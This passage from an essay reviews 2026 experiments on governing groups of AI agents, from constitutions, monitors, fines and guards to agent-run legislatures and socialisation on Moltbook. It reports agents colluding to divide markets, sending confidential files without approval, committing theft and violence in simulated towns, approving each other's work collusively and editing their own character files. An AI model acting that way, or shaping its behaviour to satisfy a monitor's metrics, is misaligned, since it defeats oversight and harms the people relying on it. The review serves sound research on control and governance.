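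| Text in a prompt | The agent's owner, or whoever runs the platform | The agent may ignore the text |
| Rules in separate software | Whoever controls the software | The software blocks the act or penalises it |

A lawyer would expect a constitution to contain rules about making rules. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes a definition along these lines for agents that help to run buildings. The constitution must bind every agent, whoever built it, and govern how lower rules, such as energy tariffs, are made or repealed. It must also be harder to amend than those rules, and machinery separate from the agents must enforce it. A list of prohibitions doesn't meet this definition, even if every agent obeys it, because it doesn't specify who may change it.

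### A written ban on collusion

In January 2026, M. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, including Pierucci, compared a constitution in a prompt with one in software in a companion paper to *Institutional AI*. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products. In every round, each agent chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in all, and a product's price fell as the firms made more of it. The agents couldn't send each other messages, but they could see past quantities, prices and profits.

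The firms could still collude by dividing the market. If one firm makes nearly all of product A and the other nearly all of product B, neither faces much competition. The researchers compared each run with the competitive benchmark, in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own quantities. They then scored the run for collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

Some agents had no rule. Others had a written constitution that banned coordinating quantities, dividing the market and holding back output, and warned that their decisions might be monitored. For a third group, a program monitored the market and warned firms that seemed to be colluding. If the signs of collusion continued, it fined them 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and could eventually suspend them. Each condition had 90 runs, spread over GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash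 and the three possible pairs of these models.

| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok agents but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini agents. Monitoring with fines lowered the score for every model and pair.

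The condition for deterrence is the same as for the price service's penalty, that the expected loss must at least equal the gain:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that the evidence leads to a sanction, S is the loss the firm should expect from that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Suppose a firm earns $1,200 a round when it competes and $1,500 when it colludes, a gain of $300, and the monitor has a 50% chance of catching it each round. A fine of 35% of the $1,500 would cost the firm $525, so its expected loss is 0.5 × $525 = $262.50, and colluding is still profitable. A fine of 75% would cost $1,125, so the expected loss rises to $562.50 and the firm does better by competing. With the smaller fine, the monitor would need a chance of just over 57% of catching the firm to make colluding unprofitable.

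The gain and the sanction have to cover the same period. If the monitor needs five rounds to build its case, the firm has already gained $1,500, and a fine of $1,125 would be too small even if it were certain to be imposed, unless the fines continued.

The condition describes agents that look ahead and never break the rules, but the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. Many agents apparently changed their behavior only after a warning or a fine, so the experiment is better evidence that sanctions can correct collusion than that the threat of sanctions prevents it.

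### A written rule that worked

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, August 2026) reports a very different result from the first experiments in a research programme called POLIS. In the experiments, an agent working for an organisation called Alpha has a confidential file and a task that needs a specialist. It can use a specialist inside Alpha or one at another organisation, Beta. It may send the file to Beta only with approval or, in some cases, after an authorised procedure for removing sensitive material.

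Sending the file to Beta without approval earns the agent 10 points. Using the specialist inside Alpha earns it between 2 and 10, depending on the scenario. Asking for approval and then using Beta earns it 9. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) each completed 96 scenarios under each of six arrangements, for a total of 384 episodes per arrangement.

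| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permissions | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
| Guard using current permissions | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Guard using original permissions | 0 | 95.6% |

The guards are programs that check each action before it happens. The weaker one let 22 violations through because the record it relied on didn't always match the file's original restriction. A guard therefore needs accurate information to work well, and in this study a well-written page did better than the weaker guard.

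No violations occurred with either the detailed rule or the better guard. Agents with the detailed rule never tried to send the file improperly, while the better guard blocked attempts in 51 episodes. In 44 of these, the agent went on to finish the task in a permitted way.

This difference matters when nobody controls all the agents. The written rule works only if every owner includes it and every model follows it. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 violations that got past the weaker guard, while two of the other models committed none, so replacing one model with another could greatly change the number of violations. A well-informed guard blocks the same actions whichever model attempts them. A company that runs all its own agents could sensibly use both the rule and the guard.

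Even with zero violations in 384 episodes, the true violation rate could still be about 1%. In a separate test that reworded the same tasks, agents with the detailed rule broke it in 1.7% of episodes, and the better guard again allowed no violations. The study involves less interaction than its title suggests. Only one model makes decisions, and once it hands the file to a suitable specialist, the program marks the task as complete. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent obeys a rule, but not whether a group of agents can govern itself.

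### Why one text worked and the other didn't

In the POLIS study, an agent that asked for approval earned 9 points instead of 10, so it gave up at most a tenth of its reward by obeying the rule. The firms in the duopoly had no approved way to earn as much as they could by colluding, and obeying meant giving up the extra profit in every round.

But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the short and detailed rules in POLIS came with the same rewards and had very different results. The detailed rule stated that ordinary changes to a file don't lift its restriction, and it told the agent what to do instead. The ban on collusion was also fairly specific about what it prohibited, but it then told each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit, and the agent's other instructions gave profit as its objective. An agent that specialised in its most profitable product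 might have thought it was complying.

The offences also differ in how easy they are to recognise. An agent can detect when it is sending a file to another organisation, but dividing a market takes two firms and usually several rounds, and no single quantity is forbidden. A firm that makes 80 units of product A might be colluding or might just be good at making A.

Each agent that faced fines also received a notice every round with its current status, its penalties so far, the number of clean rounds it needed to regain good standing, and advice to "diversify across commodities". The agents with the written ban received general text that never changed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from regular, personal guidance, which could have worked without fines.

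That guidance also resembled the scoring system. The monitor tracked how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, and Pierucci and colleagues used the same two features to score collusion. A firm that made a little of everything to satisfy the monitor would have improved its score even if the two firms together still produced too little and kept prices high. Total profits were 16% lower than in the runs without a rule, which suggests more competition, but the fines also reduced profits.

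It would help to separate these explanations if one more group of firms received the notices without losing money and another paid the fines without receiving advice. A rerun of the POLIS study could also lower the reward for asking for approval from 9 points to 5 to test whether the detailed rule still held. The comparison between the short and detailed rules is good evidence that wording matters, but the gap between the two studies will remain unexplained until somebody runs such tests.

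The price service falls between the two studies. Its limit is as clear as the POLIS rule, since an agent can count its own requests. But an agent that breaks the limit gets more answers, and it has no approved way to get them. The service's owner can't learn from either study whether a well-written paragraph could replace the penalty.

### What a legislature has to do

The researchers wrote all the rules in these two studies. Hart's rules of change give somebody the power to make and change rules. In a legislature, members with differing interests share that power, and the rules they pass bind even the members who voted against them.

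The best equal limit is 20 requests per shop, which gives each shop 10 answers a minute. But if the three shops let their agents change the limit by majority vote, two agents could vote to allow their own shops 30 requests each and the third only 10. The service would then receive 70 requests and answer five in twelve of them, so the two shops in the majority would get 12.5 answers each and the third about 4.2.

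If the new limits apply to the third shop even though its agent voted no, the agents have legislated. The example also shows why a legislature needs a constitution in the lawyer's sense. The shops could agree in advance that unequal limits require all three votes, since any of them might later be in the third shop's position. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* draws on James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1962 that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on such higher rules because they don't know what position they will be in later.

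In many systems, agents vote on the best answer to a question. The shared errors that weaken panels of AI judges affect these votes too, but even a reliable vote isn't legislation, because it settles only that question and creates no rule for the losing agents to obey afterwards.

Other projects have only some parts of a legislature. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) trained agents to defend the programmes of Flemish political parties and had them negotiate a coalition agreement on 22 topics. The agents have opposing positions, but the agreement concerns the government of Flanders and doesn't bind the agents themselves. In *Law in Silico*, a single "Legislator" agent reads a monthly summary of lawsuits and amends the law. The amendments bind the other agents, who have no vote, so this is closer to rule by decree.

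Agents can also write a constitution that never comes into force. *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) reports on 40 constitutional assemblies, each with one model playing six or seven characters, such as an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. The assemblies produced 627 clauses. All 40 prohibited "digital slavery", and about 88% included due process. One proposed an elected ombudsman who could issue temporary orders to protect agents at risk.

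The choice of model strongly affected these texts. Half the clauses written by Z-AI's model concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% of those written by GPT-OSS. When one model plays every delegate, it is hard to tell a compromise between opposing interests from that model's usual opinion. The drafts may still help human lawyers, and Ricaud and Galushko recommend them only as an aid to human lawmaking. No agent had to obey the drafts, so they can't show whether agents would follow a constitution they had written.

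### Seven governments as workflows

In April 2026, *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) drew attention to how agents organise their work by turning seven historical governments into workflows for groups of agents. In the version based on China's Tang dynasty, one agent drafts a plan and another reviews it. Rejected plans go back to the drafter, and six "ministries" carry out approved ones in parallel.

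The researchers tested each design with three models on PinchBench, a set of 23 office tasks such as managing a calendar or drafting an email. The table gives the average score as a percentage.

| Design | How it works | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | Chain of specialists | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
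| Soviet Union | Chain of specialists | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Longer chain of specialists | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | Draft, review, parallel work | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| United States | Five reviews, each able to end the task | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | Four domains work in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Seven citizens vote on a proposal | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

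The Tang design was the best design for MiniMax but the worst for Gemini. With Kimi, the reviewer sometimes rejected a plan 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before it approved any plan. Repeated rejection doesn't explain the failure with Gemini, because those tasks took 5.6 steps on average, slightly fewer than the 5.9 they took with MiniMax.

Fei and colleagues conclude that structure has a very large effect, with a gap of more than 57 percentage points between the best and worst designs for each model. They say that only the "governance specification" varied, but each specification includes a "soul prompt" for every agent, describing the character and duties of its office. The seven Athenian voters, for example, include a fiscal conservative and a civil libertarian. The designs also use between one and ten agents, and two designs add an agent that monitors the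 others. A design may therefore have done well because of its structure, its characters or the number of times it called the model.

The renaming test would help show whether the workflow or the Tang characters produced the results. The researchers could keep the Tang workflow but give its agents plain instructions to plan, review and carry out the task. They could also give the Tang characters to agents in a simple chain. If the results depended on the workflow rather than the characters, structure would be the better explanation.

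The size of the effect is uncertain too, because the researchers ran each combination of model and design only once on each set of tasks. On a second set of 104 longer tasks, the gap between the best and worst designs shrank to 8 to 12 points, and the Tang design was close to average for all three models. Its 88.2% score is therefore not a good enough reason for a company to choose that workflow.

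None of the seven designs is a legislature. The Athenian agents vote on a proposal for completing a task, such as answering an email, and the result has no force after the task ends. No agent can propose to abolish the Tang reviewer or to require a two-thirds majority in Athens. The comparison with governments helped the researchers find different ways to divide work, which is a reasonable use of history. But all the agents work for the same operator, who can change the "constitution" by editing a file.

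### Agents that live under their own rules

Three experiments from 2026 come closer, because the agents in them proposed rules, voted on them and then had to live with the results.

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had six agents play a game in which each received 10 tokens a round and decided how many to contribute to a shared fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each contributed token produced 1.5 tokens for the group but returned only 0.25 to the player who gave it. Every ten rounds, the agents could propose new rules and adopt them by majority vote. The researchers compared this game with one that had no such rules and one whose rules came from an automated search that tested many versions in advance.

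The agents' own rules helped a little. On a stability score that could reach about 0.6, groups scored 0.33 with no rules, 0.38 with their own rules and 0.47 with the rules from the search. The rules from the search were that players should contribute everything and pay to punish anyone who didn't. The self-governing agents preferred minimum contributions and appeals to fairness, and in 30 runs across three games they never proposed that players should pay to punish one another. They did propose penalties, such as 5% for contributing too little, which Crawford and Ostrom would call an "or else". But they gave nobody the job of enforcing these penalties, so their rules depended on voluntary compliance.

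Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to authorise sanctions against its own members. That is plausible, but all the agents ran on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and another model might be less reluctant. Only ten of the 30 runs used the shared-fund game, in which players could pay to punish.

Self-government did better than the rules from the search when the researchers lowered the multiplier to 0.75. Every token in the fund then lost a quarter of its value, so the sensible contribution was zero. The rules from the search still called for full contributions, and groups using them scored 0.48. Groups that made their own rules scored 0.54, slightly more than the 0.51 of groups with no rules. However, the self-governing agents could see the new multiplier, while the search had used the old one. Running the search again might have removed the difference.

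A longer experiment shows how much depends on the members. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for up to 15 days. Every town began with the same constitution, which prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents still had the tools to commit all three. At the town hall, agents could propose new rules, share out resources or punish other agents. Proposals needed 70% of the votes to pass. The table combines the paper's results with offence counts from a Polish report on the experiment, Spider's Web's *Zrobili miasteczko dla botów. Jeden zapomniał, żeby przeżyć* (2026).

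| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Offences | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | A few proposals, mostly approved |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Proposals but no votes |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | Most votes, close to deadlock |

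The same constitution didn't restrain the Gemini agents, and the Claude agents might have behaved just as well without it. There was no comparison town without a constitution or a town hall. The Claude agents' 98% approval is also weak evidence of successful debate, because they all ran on the same model and may have had few disagreements to resolve.

The mixed town had more disagreement, and it also passed a law that did nothing. The surviving agents approved a plan to create a new member called Lux, and the town hall recorded it as implemented. They spent several days on a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux, who never appeared. A vote changes a rule-in-form, but something else has to turn it into a rule-in-use.

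The laws in the third experiment did take effect, because the agents wrote them as computer code. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave five agents a shared lake. The fish left after each round doubled, up to the lake's capacity, and each agent needed seven fish a round. An agent could propose a short program that set catch limits, moved savings between agents, fined an agent or removed a member. The system tested the program on a copy of the lake and showed the voters its effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically in every later round and applied even to the agents that had opposed it.

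When the lake held up to 100 fish, the agents could catch 50 a round without shrinking the stock, and they needed only 35. A group succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. Groups that could make laws succeeded in 75.0% of their 40 runs, compared with 52.5% of 40 runs for groups that could only talk. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons, so the evidence that making laws helps is promising but not conclusive.

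Lawmaking didn't help much when fish were scarce. In the hardest version, the lake's capacity fell to 56, which allowed a catch of 28 a round, enough for four agents but not for five. Groups with laws succeeded in 2.5% of runs and groups without them in none. Agents often proposed to remove members, but when the preview named who would go, only 1.6% of these proposals passed across the three versions of the game. Success rose to 27.5% when the group started with a reserve of 100 units. In ten of the eleven successful runs, the group kept all five members by passing laws to share the reserve.

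How the ballot presented a law strongly affected whether voters approved it. Rehm held votes on different versions of one law that removed an agent. 8% of voters approved when the removal was immediate and the preview named the agent, but 55% approved when the removal would happen in a later round and the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them had understood the law. Showing voters the full code lowered support for both versions but did not close the gap.

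People might reasonably vote in a similar way. A rule that suspends the shop with the worst record next month is fairer than one that suspends a particular shop today, and the United States Constitution forbids laws that punish named people without a trial. Telling Rehm's voters that a removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning also lowered support for removing another agent by 28 points. Other shifts are harder to defend. In the hardest version of the game, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community but only 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest, so whoever writes the ballot could decide many of the votes.

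These agents were legislating in a fairly strong sense. They had a reason to disagree about who should bear the burden, and they made lasting rules that also applied to the agents that lost the vote. Rehm wrote their constitution, and the agents couldn't replace majority voting, give a law new powers or change the program that tested their proposals.

The price service's shops could divide the work in the same way. The owners would sign terms that give each shop one vote, however many agents it runs, and require all three votes to set unequal limits. The agents could then vote on ordinary changes, and the service's software would apply the results. An owner who lost a vote could replace the agent but would still have to keep to the new limit.

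## Do AI agents socialise one another?

When a shop replaces its agent, the new one may not know about the limit of 20 requests or see any reason to follow it. Human groups deal with this partly through socialisation. A new employee learns from colleagues that nobody phones clients after six, keeps to the custom when working alone, and later explains it to the next recruit. If AI agents did the same, a group of them could keep some of its rules without a program that checks every request.

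Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, define AI socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour that results from sustained interaction in an AI-only society. But an agent could change in this way and lose the habit the next day, so the employee's case suggests a stricter definition with three elements:

- Acquisition: a newcomer picks up the group's norm by interacting with its members.
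- Retention: the newcomer keeps to the norm when nobody reminds it.
- Transmission: members pass the norm on, so it outlasts the agents that began it.

Muralidharan and colleagues count a shared habit as a norm only if members have expectations about both what others do and what one ought to do. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), conventions can persist through coordination alone, while norms are backed by social regulation or the threat of sanctions.

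### Four other explanations

Suppose a new agent joins the price service and sends exactly 20 requests a minute, like all the others. The other agents may have taught it to do this, but there are four other possible causes.

| Other cause | How it could produce the behaviour | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training by the developer | The model is cautious with any shared service | Test the agent alone before it joins |
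| Configuration by the owner | The owner's instructions mention the limit | Remove the limit from the instructions |
| Imitation of the current context | The agent has just read messages that mention 20 | Remove the messages and test again |
| A shared model | Every copy of the model tends to pick 20 | Add a newcomer that runs on a different model |

To test whether agents socialise one another, an experimenter could put identical newcomers into two groups, one that keeps to 20 requests and one that keeps to 17. If each newcomer adopts its own group's number, the difference can't come from its training, its owner or its model. It could still come from imitation, so the experimenter would also have to take the newcomers out of their groups and see whether they still keep to that number.

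### How agents settle on a convention

The best evidence that agents acquire something from one another comes from the naming game, which Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran with groups of 24 agents. All the agents in a group used the same model. The game works as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees ten letters in random order, together with a record of its last five rounds: what it chose, what its partner chose and how many points it won or lost.
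3. Each agent picks a letter without knowing the other's choice.
4. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.
5. The program updates the two records and picks another pair.

The agents aren't told that they belong to a group, and they get no reward for group-wide agreement. Yet with all four models, every agent eventually chose the same letter, and with three of them this happened within about 15 rounds of play across the population. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

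The model still influenced which letter won. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty record chose M 50.8% of the time, so it had no detectable preference. By its third round the figure was 56.3%, because the agents didn't treat the two letters alike. An agent that failed with M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but one that failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Small differences like this add up over many rounds, and a developer who tested one agent on its first move would have missed them.

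Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by taking groups that had always used one letter and adding committed agents that always used the other. In one case, a single committed agent in a group of 48 (2%) was enough to convert the rest, while in another it took 67%. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Llama 3.1 groups that began with their weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. A convention among agents may therefore be very easy or very hard to overturn, depending on the model and the convention.

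The members of these groups never changed, but the two-letter results allow an estimate of what a newcomer would do. Suppose a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty record joins a group that always uses M. It picks M at once with probability 0.508, succeeds, and then repeats it with probability 0.990. Otherwise it picks Q, fails, and switches to M with probability 0.951. Its chance of choosing M in its second round is therefore:

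0.508 × 0.990 + 0.492 × 0.951 ≈ 0.97

At that rate, a group could probably replace its members one by one and keep using the same letter. Retention is much weaker, because an agent whose record is deleted goes back to choosing M about half the time. Everything it has learned is therefore in the five rounds of text that the program shows it. The letter is only a convention, since both agents gain from matching and nobody disapproves of a mismatch.

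### Learning what is expected

Muralidharan and colleagues found something closer to a norm in an experiment where agents contributed to a common fund. Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four, and in some versions each group talked before its members decided how much to give. With discussion, the agents came to agree closely about what others typically gave. The standard deviation of their answers fell from 0.85 tokens in the first three rounds to 0.10 in the last three. For their answers about what was acceptable to give, it fell from 1.01 to 0.32, so they still disagreed more about this than about what others typically gave.

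Talking didn't reliably raise contributions, but for agents that gave less than the rest of their group, it had more effect than the risk of being left with worse partners. This looks like learning from other members, but the program fed each agent's stated expectations back into its later prompts, so the experiment can't show what an agent would do without that reminder. The models were also small and fairly old.

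To study transmission, an experimenter has to replace some of the agents. Vallinder and Hughes did this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), using a game where agents could give resources to a partner, who received twice what the donor gave up. After 12 rounds, the six richest of the 12 agents survived, and six new ones replaced the rest. Each new agent read the survivors' strategies before writing its own. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents, and didn't rise reliably among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents.

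The experimenters' program gave the newcomers in this experiment a written summary, so they did not have to learn the group's ways by dealing with its members. The trend may also have a simpler explanation. If Claude tends to write a slightly more cooperative strategy whenever it revises one, cooperation would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out this drift, and adds a neutral condition to its own experiment to measure it.

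### Do Moltbook's agents learn from each other?

Unlike these experiments, Moltbook, the social network for agents, has a large and constantly changing population. Li, Li and Zhou examined its first 12 days, which produced about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments. To test whether agents responded to votes, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the best-rated and worst-rated 30%, and measured whether its next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular ones. They then shuffled the votes and repeated the calculation. The results were almost identical, so the votes had no visible influence on what agents wrote next. Commenting on a post also didn't bring an agent's later posts closer to it.

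Li, Li and Zhou also asked agents, in 45 posts, to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 of the 45 received any comments, and only one received a valid recommendation. This is weak evidence that the agents had no common points of reference, because 81% of ordinary posts received comments, so the questions may have gone unnoticed. The tests of influence are stronger evidence, but they measure subject matter and wording, so they could miss an agent that had learned from others never to share a password but still wrote about the same things as before.

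Twelve days is also a short time. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 of Moltbook's communities over 100 days and found that their vocabularies grew steadily further apart. Posts within 12 of the communities, mostly specialised ones, also became significantly more alike. This could look like newcomers learning the local way of writing.

The agents that stayed longest, those active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks, didn't become more similar to one another, although they had had the most time to learn. Newcomers fitted in from the start. On a scale where 1 means the same content, their first posts scored 0.47 for similarity to the community they had joined and 0.34 for similarity to another one picked at random. Agents that fitted in also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks on average compared with 3.4. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that agents joined and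 stayed in communities that already suited them, rather than being changed by those communities.

Sorting may not fully explain the newcomers' first posts, since an agent can read a forum before posting and imitate what it finds. Its owner may also have told it what to write about, and the dataset doesn't include the owners' instructions. But neither is socialisation as defined above.

Some agents correct others. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) cites a study by Manik and Wang in which posts with risky instructions drew significantly more norm-enforcing replies than neutral posts did. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes this enforcement as inconsistent. The developers' training could also explain these replies, so a researcher who counted them as socialisation would have to show that the agents that received them behaved differently afterwards.

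De Marzo and Garcia were more impressed by Moltbook, where they found many of the statistical regularities of human online communities. The two sets of findings are compatible because a crowd can produce such patterns without any of its members learning anything. For example, if a site shows popular posts first, a few posts will get most of the replies, whether the readers are humans or AI agents.

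### Cooperation on Moltbook

Ruan cites Yee and Sharma's study Molt Dynamics as evidence that Moltbook's agents form norms and solve tasks together, with a success rate of 6.7%. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, report the same rate for the same number of active agents (90,704) and explain how they calculated it. They searched 60,045 technical threads for those in which three or more agents exchanged at least five comments over at least half an hour. They found 164, so a success rate of 6.7% means that about 11 threads succeeded.

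A thread counted as a success if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1. Containing code was worth 0.3, valid Python syntax 0.2, tests for the code 0.2, and the quality of the comments 0.3. A thread without code could therefore score no more than 0.3, even if the agents had solved somebody's problem in plain words, while a thread with useless code could pass. The 6.7% is best understood as the share of group discussions that produced reasonably complete code.

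Group threads also scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than comparable threads with a single agent, though Yee and Koh warn that the groups may have had harder problems. Success rates are a poor measure of socialisation anyway, since people can cooperate well on a task without sharing any norms, or fail at it despite being close colleagues.

*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that Moltbook's agents had little reason to coordinate because nothing important depended on it. In other incidents in 2026, agents with a hard task and something at stake did together what none could have done alone. A shared task may well be a condition for agents to learn from one another, but only a change in the group's membership could show that they had passed anything on.

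### How much of it was people?

A person who tells an agent what to post can make it look as though the agent has picked up a group's customs. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to detect this from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Li measured this regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals by their average. Intervals of 4, 4 and 4 hours give 0, while intervals of 1, 1 and 10 hours give more than 1.

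Ning Li treats a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1, and the rest were in between. None of the six viral phenomena in the study, including the agents' "religion" and their manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The percentages are rough. An agent may post irregularly because its computer was switched off, and the timing scores had no significant relation to promotional content or to the owners' profiles. After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which gives the method some support.

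Some of the most visible agents also belonged to the site. *MoltGraph* (2026) links 2,328 agents, many created for maintenance and testing, to the founder's X account, while no other account had more than four. One of the 2,328 received the most comments of any agent in Li, Li and Zhou's data.

Even an agent that posts on a schedule has an owner who may read Moltbook. If the owner notices that short posts do well and changes the agent's instructions, the agent's behaviour adapts to the community, but the owner did the learning.

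### Childhood and adulthood for agents

OpenClaw scored zero out of four for kinship and socialisation, one of the sixteen institutions on Ruan's list. To fill the gap, Ruan proposes that agents develop in three stages, modelled on Parsons's theory of how children become adults.

| Ruan's stage | Human comparison | Process that exists | What the comparison adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before release | Childhood | Owners configure agents, and some fine-tune the model | The agent takes on its owner's values |
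| Release with a deposit | Becoming an adult | The owner loses money if the agent misbehaves | The deposit is a kind of parental investment |
| "Behavioral sedimentation" | Settling into adult roles | An agent's memory files grow and affect what it does | Many influences combine into lasting motives |

The first stage is real, but it consists of the training and configuration that any test of socialisation has to exclude. Ruan could reply that human socialisation also begins at home. But parents belong to the society their child will join, and they live by its norms, whereas the owner of a Moltbook agent is officially only a spectator.

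A deposit is a sensible safeguard that works by giving the owner a reason to supervise the agent. It is more like bail than parenting, because the payment may not change the agent at all.

The third stage would be socialisation if it happened as described, because agents would acquire motives their owners never intended from Moltbook and from trade. Ruan suggests that a mechanism called "functional cathexis" could give some goals priority inside the model, as emotional attachment does in people. Ruan presents this as a hypothesis that researchers could test by examining a model's internal workings, and argues that the institutions would be needed even if it proved false. For now, there is evidence against strong sedimentation, at least in how agents write, because agents that stayed on Moltbook for a long time didn't grow more alike.

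### Where a learned norm could be kept

People's brains change when they learn a norm from colleagues, but a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while an agent uses the model. A norm the agent learns at work therefore has to be stored in text, and it lasts only as long as the agent keeps reading that text.

| Where the norm is | Who can change it | What a new agent receives |
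|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Anyone taking part | Whatever it happens to read |
| An agent's own memory | The agent and its owner | Nothing, unless somebody copies it |
| The file that describes an agent's character | The owner, and sometimes the agent | What its own owner writes |
| Shared skills and platform rules | Whoever publishes them | The whole text on its first day |
| The model's weights | The developer | Whatever training put there |

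An agent's own memory is the most promising place to look for socialisation. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, let 50 agents with different characters write their own memories as they talked over simulated social media. They also created an agent with a strongly authoritarian character and gave its memories to 20 ordinary agents, without changing their character descriptions. The recipients' answers on personality tests moved about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent's. Swapping the character descriptions instead of the memories had a slightly smaller effect.

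Memory can therefore change an agent about as much as its owner's description of it can. But all the memories came from one unusual agent, which had written them in character, so they reflected its configuration as well as its experience. The experiment shows that memory could hold a learned norm, but not that the agents had taught one another any. The colluding agents mentioned earlier are better evidence that memory can preserve a habit learned from a partner, because they kept approving each other's work until they lost their memories.

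OpenClaw keeps an agent's character in a file called SOUL.md. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites earlier research that found agents' behaviour depends mainly on this file and not on social feedback. An agent with permission to edit the file can change its own character, and in some documented cases agents became hostile after doing so. Such edits would be a way for experience on Moltbook to change an agent permanently, though an owner might reasonably forbid them.

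Shared files are much better at reaching newcomers. Moltbook's instruction file, SKILL.md, suggests topics for posts, and Ning Li found that posts following its suggestions received 4.9 times as much engagement as others. One of the six viral phenomena also came from the platform's design. Thousands of agents can adopt a custom this way without learning it from one another. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents write a norm and vote on it, but the program stores the winning text and inserts it into their later decisions.

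A group of agents can socialise its members through a file, much as human organisations give recruits a handbook. Whether it does depends on who writes the file and how it changes. If the price service writes "send no more than 20 requests", it is configuring the agents. But if the agents add that rule themselves after a bad week, explain it to newcomers and revise it when it stops working, the file is part of how the group teaches its members.

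The slowest route is through training, which changes a model's weights. Posts by today's agents may end up in the training data of later models, and *The Moltbook Files* (2026) studies what happens when developers train models on Moltbook text. A norm spread this way would be stored in the weights, so it would survive the loss of every memory file. It would also reach agents that had never met the group, though the developer would decide which texts to include.

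### Which elements researchers have observed

Laboratory experiments provide good evidence that agents can learn at least simple conventions from one another. They retain what they learn only if somebody preserves their memory. Strategies have passed to newcomers when a program supplied those of the surviving agents, so it is still unclear whether agents would teach newcomers themselves. On Moltbook, the evidence so far favours sorting, configuration and human direction over learning as explanations of agents' behaviour.

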